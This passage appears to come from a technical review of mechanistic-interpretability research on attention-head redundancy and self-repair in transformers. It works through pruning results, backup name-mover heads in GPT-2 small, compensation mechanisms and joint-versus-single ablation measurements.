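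*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both 2019 studies for the finding that many heads can be removed with little loss of accuracy, "indicating redundancy". This is close to backwards for the heads within a pruned group. If those heads were redundant only with one another, removing all of them would hurt accuracy. When accuracy barely drops, either the heads were contributing little or the remaining components made up for their loss.

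### One head per layer

Michel and colleagues also removed groups of heads. They removed all but one head from one layer at a time, leaving the other layers intact. They tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best score. They then repeated the test on new text, keeping the head that had done best on the original text. The table shows falls in BLEU for the encoder; negative values are rises.

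| Encoder layer | Largest fall from removing one head | Fall with only the best head left | Fall on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

These figures allow a rough comparison of a group with its best member. In layer 1, the fall of 1.31 comes from keeping the most favourable head, so removing any 15 heads lowers the score by at least that much. No single head has an effect above 0.53, so the group's effect is at least 2.5 times that of its best member. The single effects of the heads whose removal lowers the score add up to 0.96, so the group's effect exceeds their sum whichever head is kept. Some heads in layer 1 probably compensate for others. But zeroing 15 heads at once may also disrupt later layers for unrelated reasons, and a control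 that removes random heads can't rule this out when the group is nearly the whole layer.

Single removal looks most misleading in layer 2. Removing any one head there did not lower the score, but keeping only one head lowered it by a significant 0.57 on new text. The comparison is imperfect because the effects of single removals were measured on the original text.

In layers 3 and 5, removing all but one head did not lower BLEU on the original text. This is partly because the remaining head was chosen as the best of 16 on that same text. On the new text, both layers lost BLEU, though only the loss in layer 3 was significant. Across all three kinds of attention, keeping one head made no significant difference on the new text in 9 of the translation model's 18 layers, or in any of BERT's 12. One head is therefore enough in about half of the translation model's layers, if only one layer is reduced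 at a time. It is far from enough in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, where BLEU fell by 13.56 on the original text and 18.89 on the new text.

### Pruning until the model fails

To remove heads from the whole model at once, Michel and colleagues needed an order. They gave each head a switch ξ<sub>h</sub>, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and scored the head by

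I<sub>h</sub> = E|∂L/∂ξ<sub>h</sub>|

This score is the average size of the change in the loss L per unit change in the switch, for small changes. They then removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring ones.

Removing about 58 heads caused no noticeable harm to either model. That was 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's. Performance dropped sharply when more were removed, although BERT tolerated the loss of 50% or 60% on some other tasks. While 88 of the 96 encoder heads had no significant effect when removed individually, the translation model could not lose much more than a fifth of all its heads together.

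Part of the gap arises because the three kinds of attention differ in how many heads they can lose. When Michel and colleagues pruned each kind separately, performance dropped catastrophically once more than 60% of the decoder-to-encoder attention heads were gone. With only 20% of the encoder's own attention heads left, the model still produced translations with a BLEU of around 30.

Removing about 77 encoder heads lowered BLEU by around 6, at least 11 times the effect of removing the best single head. A ratio of 11 is possible even if the effects of the 77 heads simply add, so the sum of the single effects is more informative. All the harmful single effects in the encoder add up to only 2.56 BLEU, less than half the drop from removing the group. Many of the heads that looked unnecessary alone were evidently contributing something. Without a test on smaller groups, it is unclear how much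 of the extra damage occurred because the heads can substitute for one another, and how much because removing so many pushed the model far outside its normal range.

Michel and colleagues also tried pruning heads in order of their single-removal effects, which gave worse results than pruning by the gradient scores. Neither order accounts for heads that can substitute for each other, since both score each head with all the others in place.

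Some heads seem to become redundant during training. In the first two passes through the training data, removing heads from a smaller German-to-English model lowered BLEU in proportion to the share removed, as if most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score.

### Pruning with retraining

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share. Their main model translated English into Russian and had 48 encoder heads, in six layers of eight. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

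L = L<sub>xent</sub> + λ Σ<sub>h</sub> P(g<sub>h</sub> ≠ 0)

L<sub>xent</sub> is the ordinary translation loss, g<sub>h</sub> is the gate on head h, and a larger λ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU. For a version trained on film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, removing 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU.

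The heads that survived pruning longest had recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's object, and one to the rarest words in the sentence. A model with 17 heads left still had heads for every function Voita and colleagues identified. In the full model, several heads tracked the same grammatical relation, so they might compensate for one another, but the study did not remove them as a group without retraining.

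The retraining matters because it let the encoder reorganise as heads were removed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the encoder's functions, but they saw functions move between heads within the encoder. For example, heads that tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. A head's function could therefore move to another head before its gate closed, even if the original model needed that head. The experiment shows that a translation model can work with ten encoder heads, but not that the other 38 did nothing in the original model or that the original model already contained substitutes for them.

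The extra heads may also have helped the model learn. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three kinds of attention, one model with 36 of its 144 heads left scored 29.06, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model with the same 36 heads trained from scratch scored 28.56.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, reports a similar count for a simplified attention model with H heads, trained on data with a known number F of hidden features. About H − F heads can be removed without significant loss, leaving roughly one per feature. This count indicates how many heads the task requires, but it would be the same whether the surplus heads were copies of the others or idle.

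### OPT-66B

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, ran the pruning experiment on a far larger language model, Meta's OPT-66B, which has 64 layers of 72 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly commonsense reasoning and question answering, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. Testing the removal of each of the 4,608 heads in turn would have taken too much computation, so they ranked heads with a gradient score like that of Michel and colleagues and removed them 10% at a time. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads, some 3,200, were gone. With no examples in the prompt, removing those heads and 20% of the MLPs together lowered average accuracy by only five percentage points.

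The translation model lost 20% of its heads, BERT 40% and OPT-66B 70%, but these figures don't establish that redundancy grows with size. The models also differ in design and training, and they were tested on different tasks with different scores. Accuracy can also fail to reflect a good deal of damage. On two of the tasks, OPT-66B became more accurate without examples in the prompt after losing 70% of its heads, and on a third its accuracy was low to begin with. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model may be undertrained for this kind of task, in which case many of the heads may have had little to contribute. It is fairer to compare models from one family, such as Pythia or Qwen2.5, on the same task.

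### What a pruning curve leaves out

A pruning curve shows the group effect for one series of increasingly large groups of heads. To calculate the group-to-best ratio, we also need the largest effect of any single head in each group, which the curve doesn't show. Two hypothetical models with ten heads each show how much this matters.

In the first model, seven heads do nothing and the other three add 1, 2 and 5 to the score, independently of one another. Pruning from the least important head upwards does no damage for seven steps, and the total damage then rises to 1, 3 and 8. In the second model, all ten heads are interchangeable and any three are enough for the full score. The damage is 1 with two heads left, 3 with one and 8 with none, so the two pruning curves are identical. For the full set of ten heads, the first model has a ratio of 8/5, or 1.6. In the second, the ratio is undefined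 because removing any single head has no effect.

On the flat part of a curve, the group effect is close to zero, so there is no evidence that the removed heads carry the behaviour, jointly or individually. But the curve also stays flat if two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other and only one has been removed, which makes the removed head look unused.

Bansal and colleagues' curve therefore gives no ratio. A rough ratio is possible for the translation encoder only because Michel and colleagues also published the effect of removing each encoder head.

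### A null result in Geneformer

A group test can also show no effect for heads that looked important. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer with 324 heads that reads the activity of genes in a cell instead of text. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well their attention matched a database of genes known to regulate one another, then zeroed the top heads in groups. The score was the AUROC for using attention between genes to predict which genes would change when an experiment suppressed another gene. AUROC is the probability of ranking a gene that changes above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.

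The model scored 0.704 intact, 0.704 without the top 5 or top 10 heads, 0.703 without the top 20 and 0.701 without the top 50. None of the differences was statistically significant. Because all 50 heads were removed together, compensation among them can't explain the lack of a significant drop, and the test gives no evidence that they produce the behaviour.

Kendiukhov calls this pattern "distributed redundancy", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The other 274 heads may have compensated for the loss of these heads, but it may also be, more simply, that these heads had little to contribute. How much each gene's activity varies between cells was enough on its own to score 0.881, and adding attention to such simple statistics did not improve the predictions.

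The null is also weaker than it looks. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score significantly, to 0.697, but removing 50 had almost no effect, so the random groups give no stable baseline. More fundamentally, the score appears to come from the attention weights in layer 13 (layers are numbered 0 to 17). If so, heads in later layers could not affect it, however important they were to the model's output. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score exactly unchanged.

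Kendiukhov did check that the interventions affected the model. Flattening the attention patterns of top-ranked heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. But this doesn't show that the interventions could change a score taken from layer 13. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a case with a known causal signal that the method detects. If the test were repeated with a score taken from the model's final output, all 324 heads could at least affect the score.

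## Name-copying heads in GPT-2 small

Removing the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small hardly affects its performance on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but removing eight others along with them halves the model's preference for the right name. This is the most studied case of redundancy among attention heads, though researchers disagree about what the eight heads do. In Geneformer, by contrast, removing 50 highly ranked heads changed nothing, and no further test showed that they mattered.

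### The circuit

Wang and colleagues describe a three-stage circuit. Several heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has appeared before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), carry that information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream.

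The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9 and both counts start at zero. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching, their method of changing only a head's direct route to the logits to measure its direct effect, excluding its influence on other heads. The name movers place 59% of their attention on the right name, on average. They also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover's value and output matrices, it was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

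Two other heads, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss on confident mistakes.

### How the backups came to light

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three known ones together. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found other heads writing the answer. They called the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers.

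The count of eight backup heads depends on a cut-off, and the group is mixed. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly copy the wrong name. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, and none of the three name movers is in an earlier layer, so ablating the name movers can't change what these two heads write. They are on the list because their direct effect was large after the ablation, which doesn't mean that the ablation increased it.

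The usual test of a circuit, which compares its logit difference with the model's, would not have revealed the backup heads. The full 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers comes within 0.1, so it does at least as well on this test. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and check that the two still agree. The simpler circuit fails when they remove a whole class of heads, because it lacks the model's substitutes, while the 26-head circuit passes. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the 26-head circuit and the model 3.09 apart, so even the larger circuit is incomplete.

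### Removing both sets together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the group effects directly. It used zero ablation and a single sentence template, on which the intact logit difference is 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Group effect | Joint-to-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

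Removing random sets of the same size had roughly additive effects, so the last row doesn't simply reflect the harm of losing eleven heads.

Within each set, the effects are slightly subadditive. A researcher who tested only the primaries, or only the backups, would find no sign of compensation, because all of it occurs between the two sets. Removing the backups has an effect of 0.30 when the primaries are in place and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when they are gone. Likewise, removing the primaries has an effect of 0.28 with the backups in place and 1.00 without them. These numbers alone don't determine which set is the backup, which depends on which heads write the answer in the intact model.

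The backup heads also seem to compensate for one another a little once they are active. With the primary heads removed, removing a single backup causes an average drop of 0.102. The eight individual drops add up to about 0.82, compared with a drop of 1.02 when all eight are removed together.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports sums of single-head effects, not each head's effect, so the group-to-best ratio can only be bounded. The effects of the three primaries sum to 0.30, so the largest is at least 0.10 and the ratio is at most 1.30/0.10 = 13. If no single effect is negative, no head can have an effect larger than 0.37, the sum for the backups, so the ratio is at least 1.30/0.37 = 3.5. On the same assumption, the group excess is between 0.93 and 1.20.

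The lower bound of 3.5 is less certain than the upper one. Two of the backups mostly copy the wrong name, so removing one of them could raise the score. If such negative effects totaled −0.20, the other backups' effects would sum to 0.57, and the ratio could be as low as 2.3. Even then, no single head would account for the group's effect.

With all eleven heads removed, the model still keeps half its logit difference and picks the right name 71% of the time. Either other components also supply the answer, or the heads that normally oppose it now do so less strongly.

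### Which heads make up the loss

The primaries directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, nearly all of it, yet removing them lowers the logit difference by only 0.28. *Conditional Co-Ablation* adds up the heads' direct contributions before and after the removal, which shows where the gap between these two figures comes from. In the table below, the row for other components is the total minus the heads' contributions.

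| Source | Intact model | Primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Other components | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The backup heads' contribution roughly triples, which is the result the paper emphasizes, but the other 133 heads compensate for just as much of the loss. Their combined contribution counts against the correct name in the intact model and slightly favors it after the removal. The most likely explanation is that the negative name movers, which are among these heads, have less to counteract once the primary name movers stop writing "Mary".

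A rise in direct contribution doesn't prove that the model depends on it. To test this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the primaries and held the eight backups at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response helps. This is only about half of 1.11, possibly because other components compensated for the frozen backups. The comparison with random heads is also weak, because freezing eight of them lowered the logit difference by 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

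Freezing a different set of eight heads, none on Wang and colleagues' list, caused a drop of 1.36. The listed backups are therefore not the only heads involved and may not be the most important. This fits the table, where half the compensation comes from elsewhere.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of recovery self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* reports it in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, on prompts that ask for facts. Ablating one attention layer caused later layers to compensate for part of its lost effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

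Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model and so trains it to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They ablated heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of training data, and defined

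self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Applied to the logit difference in the IOI case, the formula gives −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24, so the model recovers 89% of what the primaries contributed.

Recovery on ordinary text is usually less complete and far less regular. Many heads in later layers show self-repair on average, but the amount varies widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model does better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect hardly predicts the result of ablation. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They think it does limited harm to the search for circuits, since a few heads matter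 so much more than the rest that they would rank near the top even if ablation greatly underestimated their importance. That argument fails for IOI, because ablating all three main heads has so little effect.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Part of the recovery involves no other head or MLP. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by S, a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

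Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The kind of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, S fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation could raise the correct logit although the head had been contributing to it.

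Two later results make rescaling look less important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its IOI experiments with the normalisation fixed at its values from the intact model. Removing the primaries still increased the backups' effect on the model's output, by 81% as much as when the normalisation was free to change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling.

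The choice of score probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 30% estimate. Rushing and Nanda measure a single logit, which can be large. Ahmad and colleagues measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and rescaling multiplies only that difference. If the example above had a logit difference of 3 instead of a single logit of 15, the first term would be 0.06, and the score would fall by 0.45. Using a logit difference therefore removes most of this kind of self-repair from a comparison between a group of heads and its best member.

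### Neurons that stop opposing

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda identify is the loss of an opposing effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

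They found many such neurons in the last MLP layer. When they ablated a head just before that layer in Pythia-160M, the neuron that offset the ablation most was usually one that had been lowering the correct logit and now lowered it less. On any given token, a few neurons account for much of the offset. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differ from text to text. Even the most frequent one in Pythia-160M was among the top ten for only 16% of the tokens.

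Rushing and Nanda also doubt that the backup name movers are reserves. On general text, these heads sometimes copy names even when the model is intact. They also start copying names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the primaries normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can respond to a signal that a task needs doing. In this account, the first head to respond does the task and writes a signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from responding. If the first head is missing, so is that signal, and later heads respond.

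One head in GPT-2 medium fits this idea, because adding its own output to its input makes it contribute less. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that induction heads don't show self-repair, so the idea may apply only to tasks that several layers can perform equally well.

### Compensation as a counterweight

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that a later component always responds to the main component at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone has intervened. Ablation changes the main component's signal, so the later component's contribution changes with it. On this account, compensation is not a reaction to damage, though it looks like a repair to a researcher who compares only the results before and after ablation.

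To test this, they vary the signal by degrees. They take two prompts that differ only in what determines the answer, such as an IOI sentence and the same sentence with the names exchanged. If the main component has the value a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and m is the midpoint, they set it to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, at 0 it doesn't favour either answer, and at −1 it has the value from the other prompt. At each dose, they measure the contribution E<sub>r</sub> of a later component r as the damage from replacing its output with the one it has on the other prompt. They claim that between λ = −1 and λ = 1 it follows a straight line:

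E<sub>r</sub>(λ) = own<sub>r</sub> + γ<sub>r</sub>λ

own<sub>r</sub> is what r contributes when the main component is neutral, and γ<sub>r</sub> is the fixed rate. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ<sub>r</sub> is negative, which means r contributes more as the main signal weakens, and a relay if γ<sub>r</sub> is positive, which means r passes the signal on.

In the main test, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true or false. One or two neurons account for just over half of the effect in each model. Of 81 later components, mostly finer-grained than heads, 68 respond at a measurable rate, and 52 of these are counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposes the right answer by 2.1 in the intact model. It opposes the answer less as the main signal weakens, and supports it by 3.9 at the most extreme dose, well beyond λ = −1.

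The next test used the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, with name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the main component. Ten heads in the published circuit are in later layers, so they could respond. Seven of them show the linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

| Head | Role | Slope γ (standard error) | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 (0.021) | Yes |
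| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 (0.010) | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 (0.006) | Yes |
| 11.6 | Labelled a backup | −0.058 (0.005) | Yes |
| 10.0 | Primary name mover | −0.055 (0.012) | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (0.025) | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 (0.002) | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 (0.007) | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (0.007) | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (0.006) | No |

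Head 10.7 responds by far the most strongly. Earlier work by McDougall and colleagues showed that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. It suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers stop promoting it. This supports the explanation above for the change in the other 133 heads.

The evidence that the law describes the backups themselves is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues count 11.6 as a backup, but it isn't one of Wang and colleagues' eight. Of those eight, four follow the line, two show no measurable slope, and two are in layer 9 and can't respond to the change. One of the two without a measurable slope, 10.6, is the head that *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses as its example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the primaries are removed. Both results can be right, since Ahmad and colleagues' measure includes what later components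 do with a head's output, but the law still doesn't describe this backup.

The count of seven also depends on the analysis. Without the measurements at the normal dose, two of the ten heads no longer qualify, and a head in layer 8 qualifies even though the change can't affect it. With a different reference for the measurements, all ten qualify.

Head 11.10 is the exception. Its response is curved, but when Ahmad and colleagues fix 10.7 along with the main heads, the response becomes a straight line nearly four times as steep. When 10.7 was not fixed, it absorbed most of the change that would otherwise have reached 11.10, so even heads that oppose the answer can mask one another.

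### Gradual response or switch

*Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the primaries by 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and the average effect of ablating one backup was 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, respectively. The effect grew in almost equal steps, as Ahmad and colleagues' fixed-rate account would predict. If the backups switched on when the primaries failed, the effect should change little at first and then abruptly.

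This is good evidence against a single switch shared by all the backups on every prompt, but weaker evidence against switches in general, because these figures are averages over heads and prompts. If each head switched on at a different level for each prompt, the average would also rise smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues' curves are averages too. Their extra doses lie between the ones they used to fit the line, so the results at those doses show that the response is smooth but not that it is straight. In the true-or-false task, a slight curve predicts the responses at those doses better than a straight line does.

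### Is the group excess redundancy?

A negative slope means only that a head contributes more when the main signal is weaker. The head could be a backup that starts contributing or a counterweight that subtracts less. Suppose two models each have a primary head that adds 4 to the score, a second head, and other components that together add 5. In one model, the second head is a backup that adds nothing while the primary head is present and 3 when it is removed. In the other, the second head is a counterweight that subtracts 3 while the primary head is present and nothing when it is removed.

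| | Backup | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Intact score | 9 | 6 |
| Effect of removing the primary | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing the second head | 0 | −3 |
| Effect of removing both | 4 | 1 |
| Interaction (group effect minus sum) | 3 | 3 |
| Group excess | 3 | 0 |

If ablation amounts to setting λ to 0, both second heads have γ = −3, and the interaction in each model is −γ = 3. The slope and the interaction therefore can't distinguish the backup from the suppressor. The group excess can, because it measures whether the second head supports the behaviour once the primary is gone. That depends on own<sub>r</sub>, which is 3 for the backup and 0 for the suppressor.

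In GPT-2 small, the backups as a set pass this test because they don't oppose the right name in either case. They support it by 0.30 with the primaries in place and by 1.02 without them. Calling the group excess "redundancy" is therefore reasonable here, even if each backup responds at a fixed rate and nothing switches on. On Ahmad and colleagues' reading, though, the backups would be heads that are always partly active, not spares. Their reading also implies that the 89% recovery overstates the redundancy, because about half of it comes from outside the backups and probably includes a good deal of weakened opposition to the right name.

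Suppression could inflate the group excess itself. Neither negative name mover is among the eleven heads, so both could respond in every run. If a suppressor cancels a fixed share of the other heads' output, it shrinks all their effects equally and leaves both ratios unchanged. But suppose two heads add 2 each, and a suppressor cancels 80% of anything above 2. The intact score is 2.4, removing one head leaves 2, and removing both leaves 0. The group-to-best ratio is then 2.4/0.4 = 6, although neither head compensates for the other's removal.

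Repeating the eleven-head comparison with heads 10.7 and 11.10 held at their normal outputs throughout would settle this. If the group excess stayed near 1, it would come from the name movers and their backups. If most of it disappeared, the apparent redundancy would come largely from suppression. Deciding between a switch and a fixed rate requires dose curves for single heads on single prompts, which may look quite different from the averages, given how much Rushing and Nanda's results vary from token to token.

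## Two small models trained for a single task

GPT-2 small has far too many heads to ablate every group of them, but a model with 16 heads has only 65,535 groups, few enough to test them all. Two studies used models of this size, one to sort numbers and one to classify the debris of particle collisions. Neither tested every group, but both compared the effect of ablating several heads jointly with the effects of ablating each one alone. Joint ablation did far more damage than the sum of the single effects in the sorting models, but mostly less than that sum in the classifier.

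### Sorting lists of numbers

Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, trained transformers with four layers of four heads to sort or reverse lists of whole numbers from 1 to 99. Each layer also has an MLP, so a model has 20 components. The training lists had three to seven numbers. Ye tested each model on longer lists, at a length where it got between 20% and 75% of them right. An answer counted as right only if every number was in its place. Ye trained ten models for each task, using a different random seed for each.

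Ye gave each of the 20 components two scores. The first was the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the component's weights, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in them. The second was the drop in accuracy after mean-ablating that component alone. Ye then ranked the components by each score and compared the rankings. A "Gradient Bloat" ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "Hidden Hero" ranks at least six places lower.

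The ten sorting models have 35 Bloat heads, an average of 3.5 per model. Ablating one of these heads reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while ablating all of a model's Bloat heads together reduced it by 43.8 points, 14.1 times as much.

The 3.1 is an average over the members of each group and then over the ten models, so this ratio compares a group with its average head, not its best one. The best head does at least as much damage as the average one, so the group-to-best ratio can't be higher. If four heads had single effects of 6, 3, 2 and 1, for example, dividing by the best instead of the average would halve the result. The joint-to-sum ratio is easier to estimate. With 3.5 heads per group, the single effects sum to about 11 points, so the group effect is about four times the sum.

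The averages conceal large differences between models, as two of the ten show:

| | Average single effect | Group effect | Group ÷ average | Group − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 9.0 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Another model | −0.5 | 73.0 | −146 | 73.5 |
| Average of ten | 3.1 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 40.7 |

In the first model, the group must contain at least two heads, so the single effects sum to at least 18 points. The group effect is only 14, so this group is subadditive even though the average is strongly superadditive. In the second model, the average single effect is −0.5, which is so close to zero that dividing by it gives a meaningless ratio. If the average were 0.5, the ratio would be 146 instead of −146, while the difference would be 72.5 instead of 73.5. Any ratio should therefore be reported with the group excess. The figures in the last column are upper limits on the group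 excess because they subtract the average single effect rather than the best one.

Even the overall ratio is approximate. The ten single-effect figures average 3.18, not 3.1, which lowers the ratio to 13.8. In two models, accuracy fell to zero, so the score couldn't measure any further damage.

### Where the extra damage could come from

The Bloats' combined effect is four times the sum of their single effects, which suggests that they compensate for one another, but part of this gap comes from how Ye chose them. A head counts as a Bloat partly because its single effect is low, so the selection favours heads whose effects were underestimated.

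The choice of score may also contribute, but errors multiplying over a long list would have too small an effect to explain the result. Suppose a model sorts 68% of nine-number lists correctly and its errors are independent. It then gets each number right 95.8% of the time, and an ablation that lowers list accuracy by 3.1 points lowers accuracy per number by about half a point. Three and a half such losses would leave 58% of the lists correct, a fall of 10 points rather than 44. More likely, the models had a margin, which can make additive heads look like backups when the score is accuracy. Measuring the logit difference would show whether the heads' contributions add.

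Ye also has no random groups for comparison. The random sets in *Conditional Co-Ablation* were roughly additive, but they contained eleven heads, which is 8% of GPT-2 small, while 3.5 heads are 22% of Ye's models. The Bloats are also concentrated in the second layer. In the workshop version of Ye's paper, each of that layer's four heads was a Bloat in five or six of the ten sorting models, so removing a model's Bloats can remove most of the layer's attention.

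How heads divide up sorting can change during training. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, followed a one-layer model with two heads as it learned to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. At first, the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each specialised in its own range. When neighbouring numbers in the training lists were closer together, one head began to suppress copying instead.

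These arrangements would give different results in Ye's test. Heads with overlapping ranges could replace each other, which would make them superadditive. If each head handled half the numbers, losing either one would spoil nearly every list, because fewer than one list in a thousand falls entirely in one half. Losing both would then reduce exact-match accuracy hardly more than losing one. Ye stopped training once a model reached 90% accuracy or 15,000 steps, so some of the models may still have had overlapping heads, but this is only a guess because a four-layer model with MLPs need not develop in the same way.

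### Gradients and single ablations

Ye's main conclusion is that gradients misrank components, and more so on harder tasks. The rank correlation between gradient and ablation scores averaged 0.73 for reversal but 0.32 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.11 to 0.73 between models. In the workshop version's example, the sorting model with a correlation of −0.11, ablating two Heroes cut accuracy from 65.0% to 33.0%, while ablating two Bloats raised it to 68.5%.

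But this conclusion assumes that single ablation gives the correct ranking, and the joint results are a good reason to doubt that. Across the sorting models, ablating the top two Bloats together lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the top two Heroes. The Bloats had high gradient scores and low single-ablation scores, so the gradients were the better guide for these pairs. The two scores still disagree, but much of the error may come from single ablation.

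The labels don't seem very stable. Two tables in the workshop version count the Bloats in the same nine sorting models, and the counts match for only one model. In that version, removing a model's Bloats also lowered its score by just 2.9 points on average on lists of the lengths used in training, and only one model lost more than 6. The shorter lists or a different choice of heads may explain the difference from 43.8.

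Ye's gradient score is also a crude one. It measures sensitivity to changes in a head's weights, which is not the same as the effect of replacing the head's output. The usual gradient method for that purpose is attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write its estimate as

Δ̂ = ∇<sub>a</sub>M · δ

where M is the model's score, a is the component's output and δ is the change in that output. The estimate assumes that the score responds in a straight line. Zhang and Wang trace most of its error to the layers after the component, whose curvature is 2 to 66 times that of the component itself. They correct it by adding ½δᵀHδ, where H holds the second derivatives of the score. In the best case, on Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the correction that proceeds in several small steps reduced the error by 82%.

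Even a perfect correction of this kind would reproduce only the single effects. When two components change together, the joint change is approximately

Δ<sub>12</sub> ≈ Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + δ<sub>1</sub>ᵀH<sub>12</sub>δ<sub>2</sub>

The last term is the interaction between them, which a ranking of individual components leaves out. Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components. That is a serious obstacle in a large model, but each of Ye's models has only 190 pairs, few enough to ablate directly.

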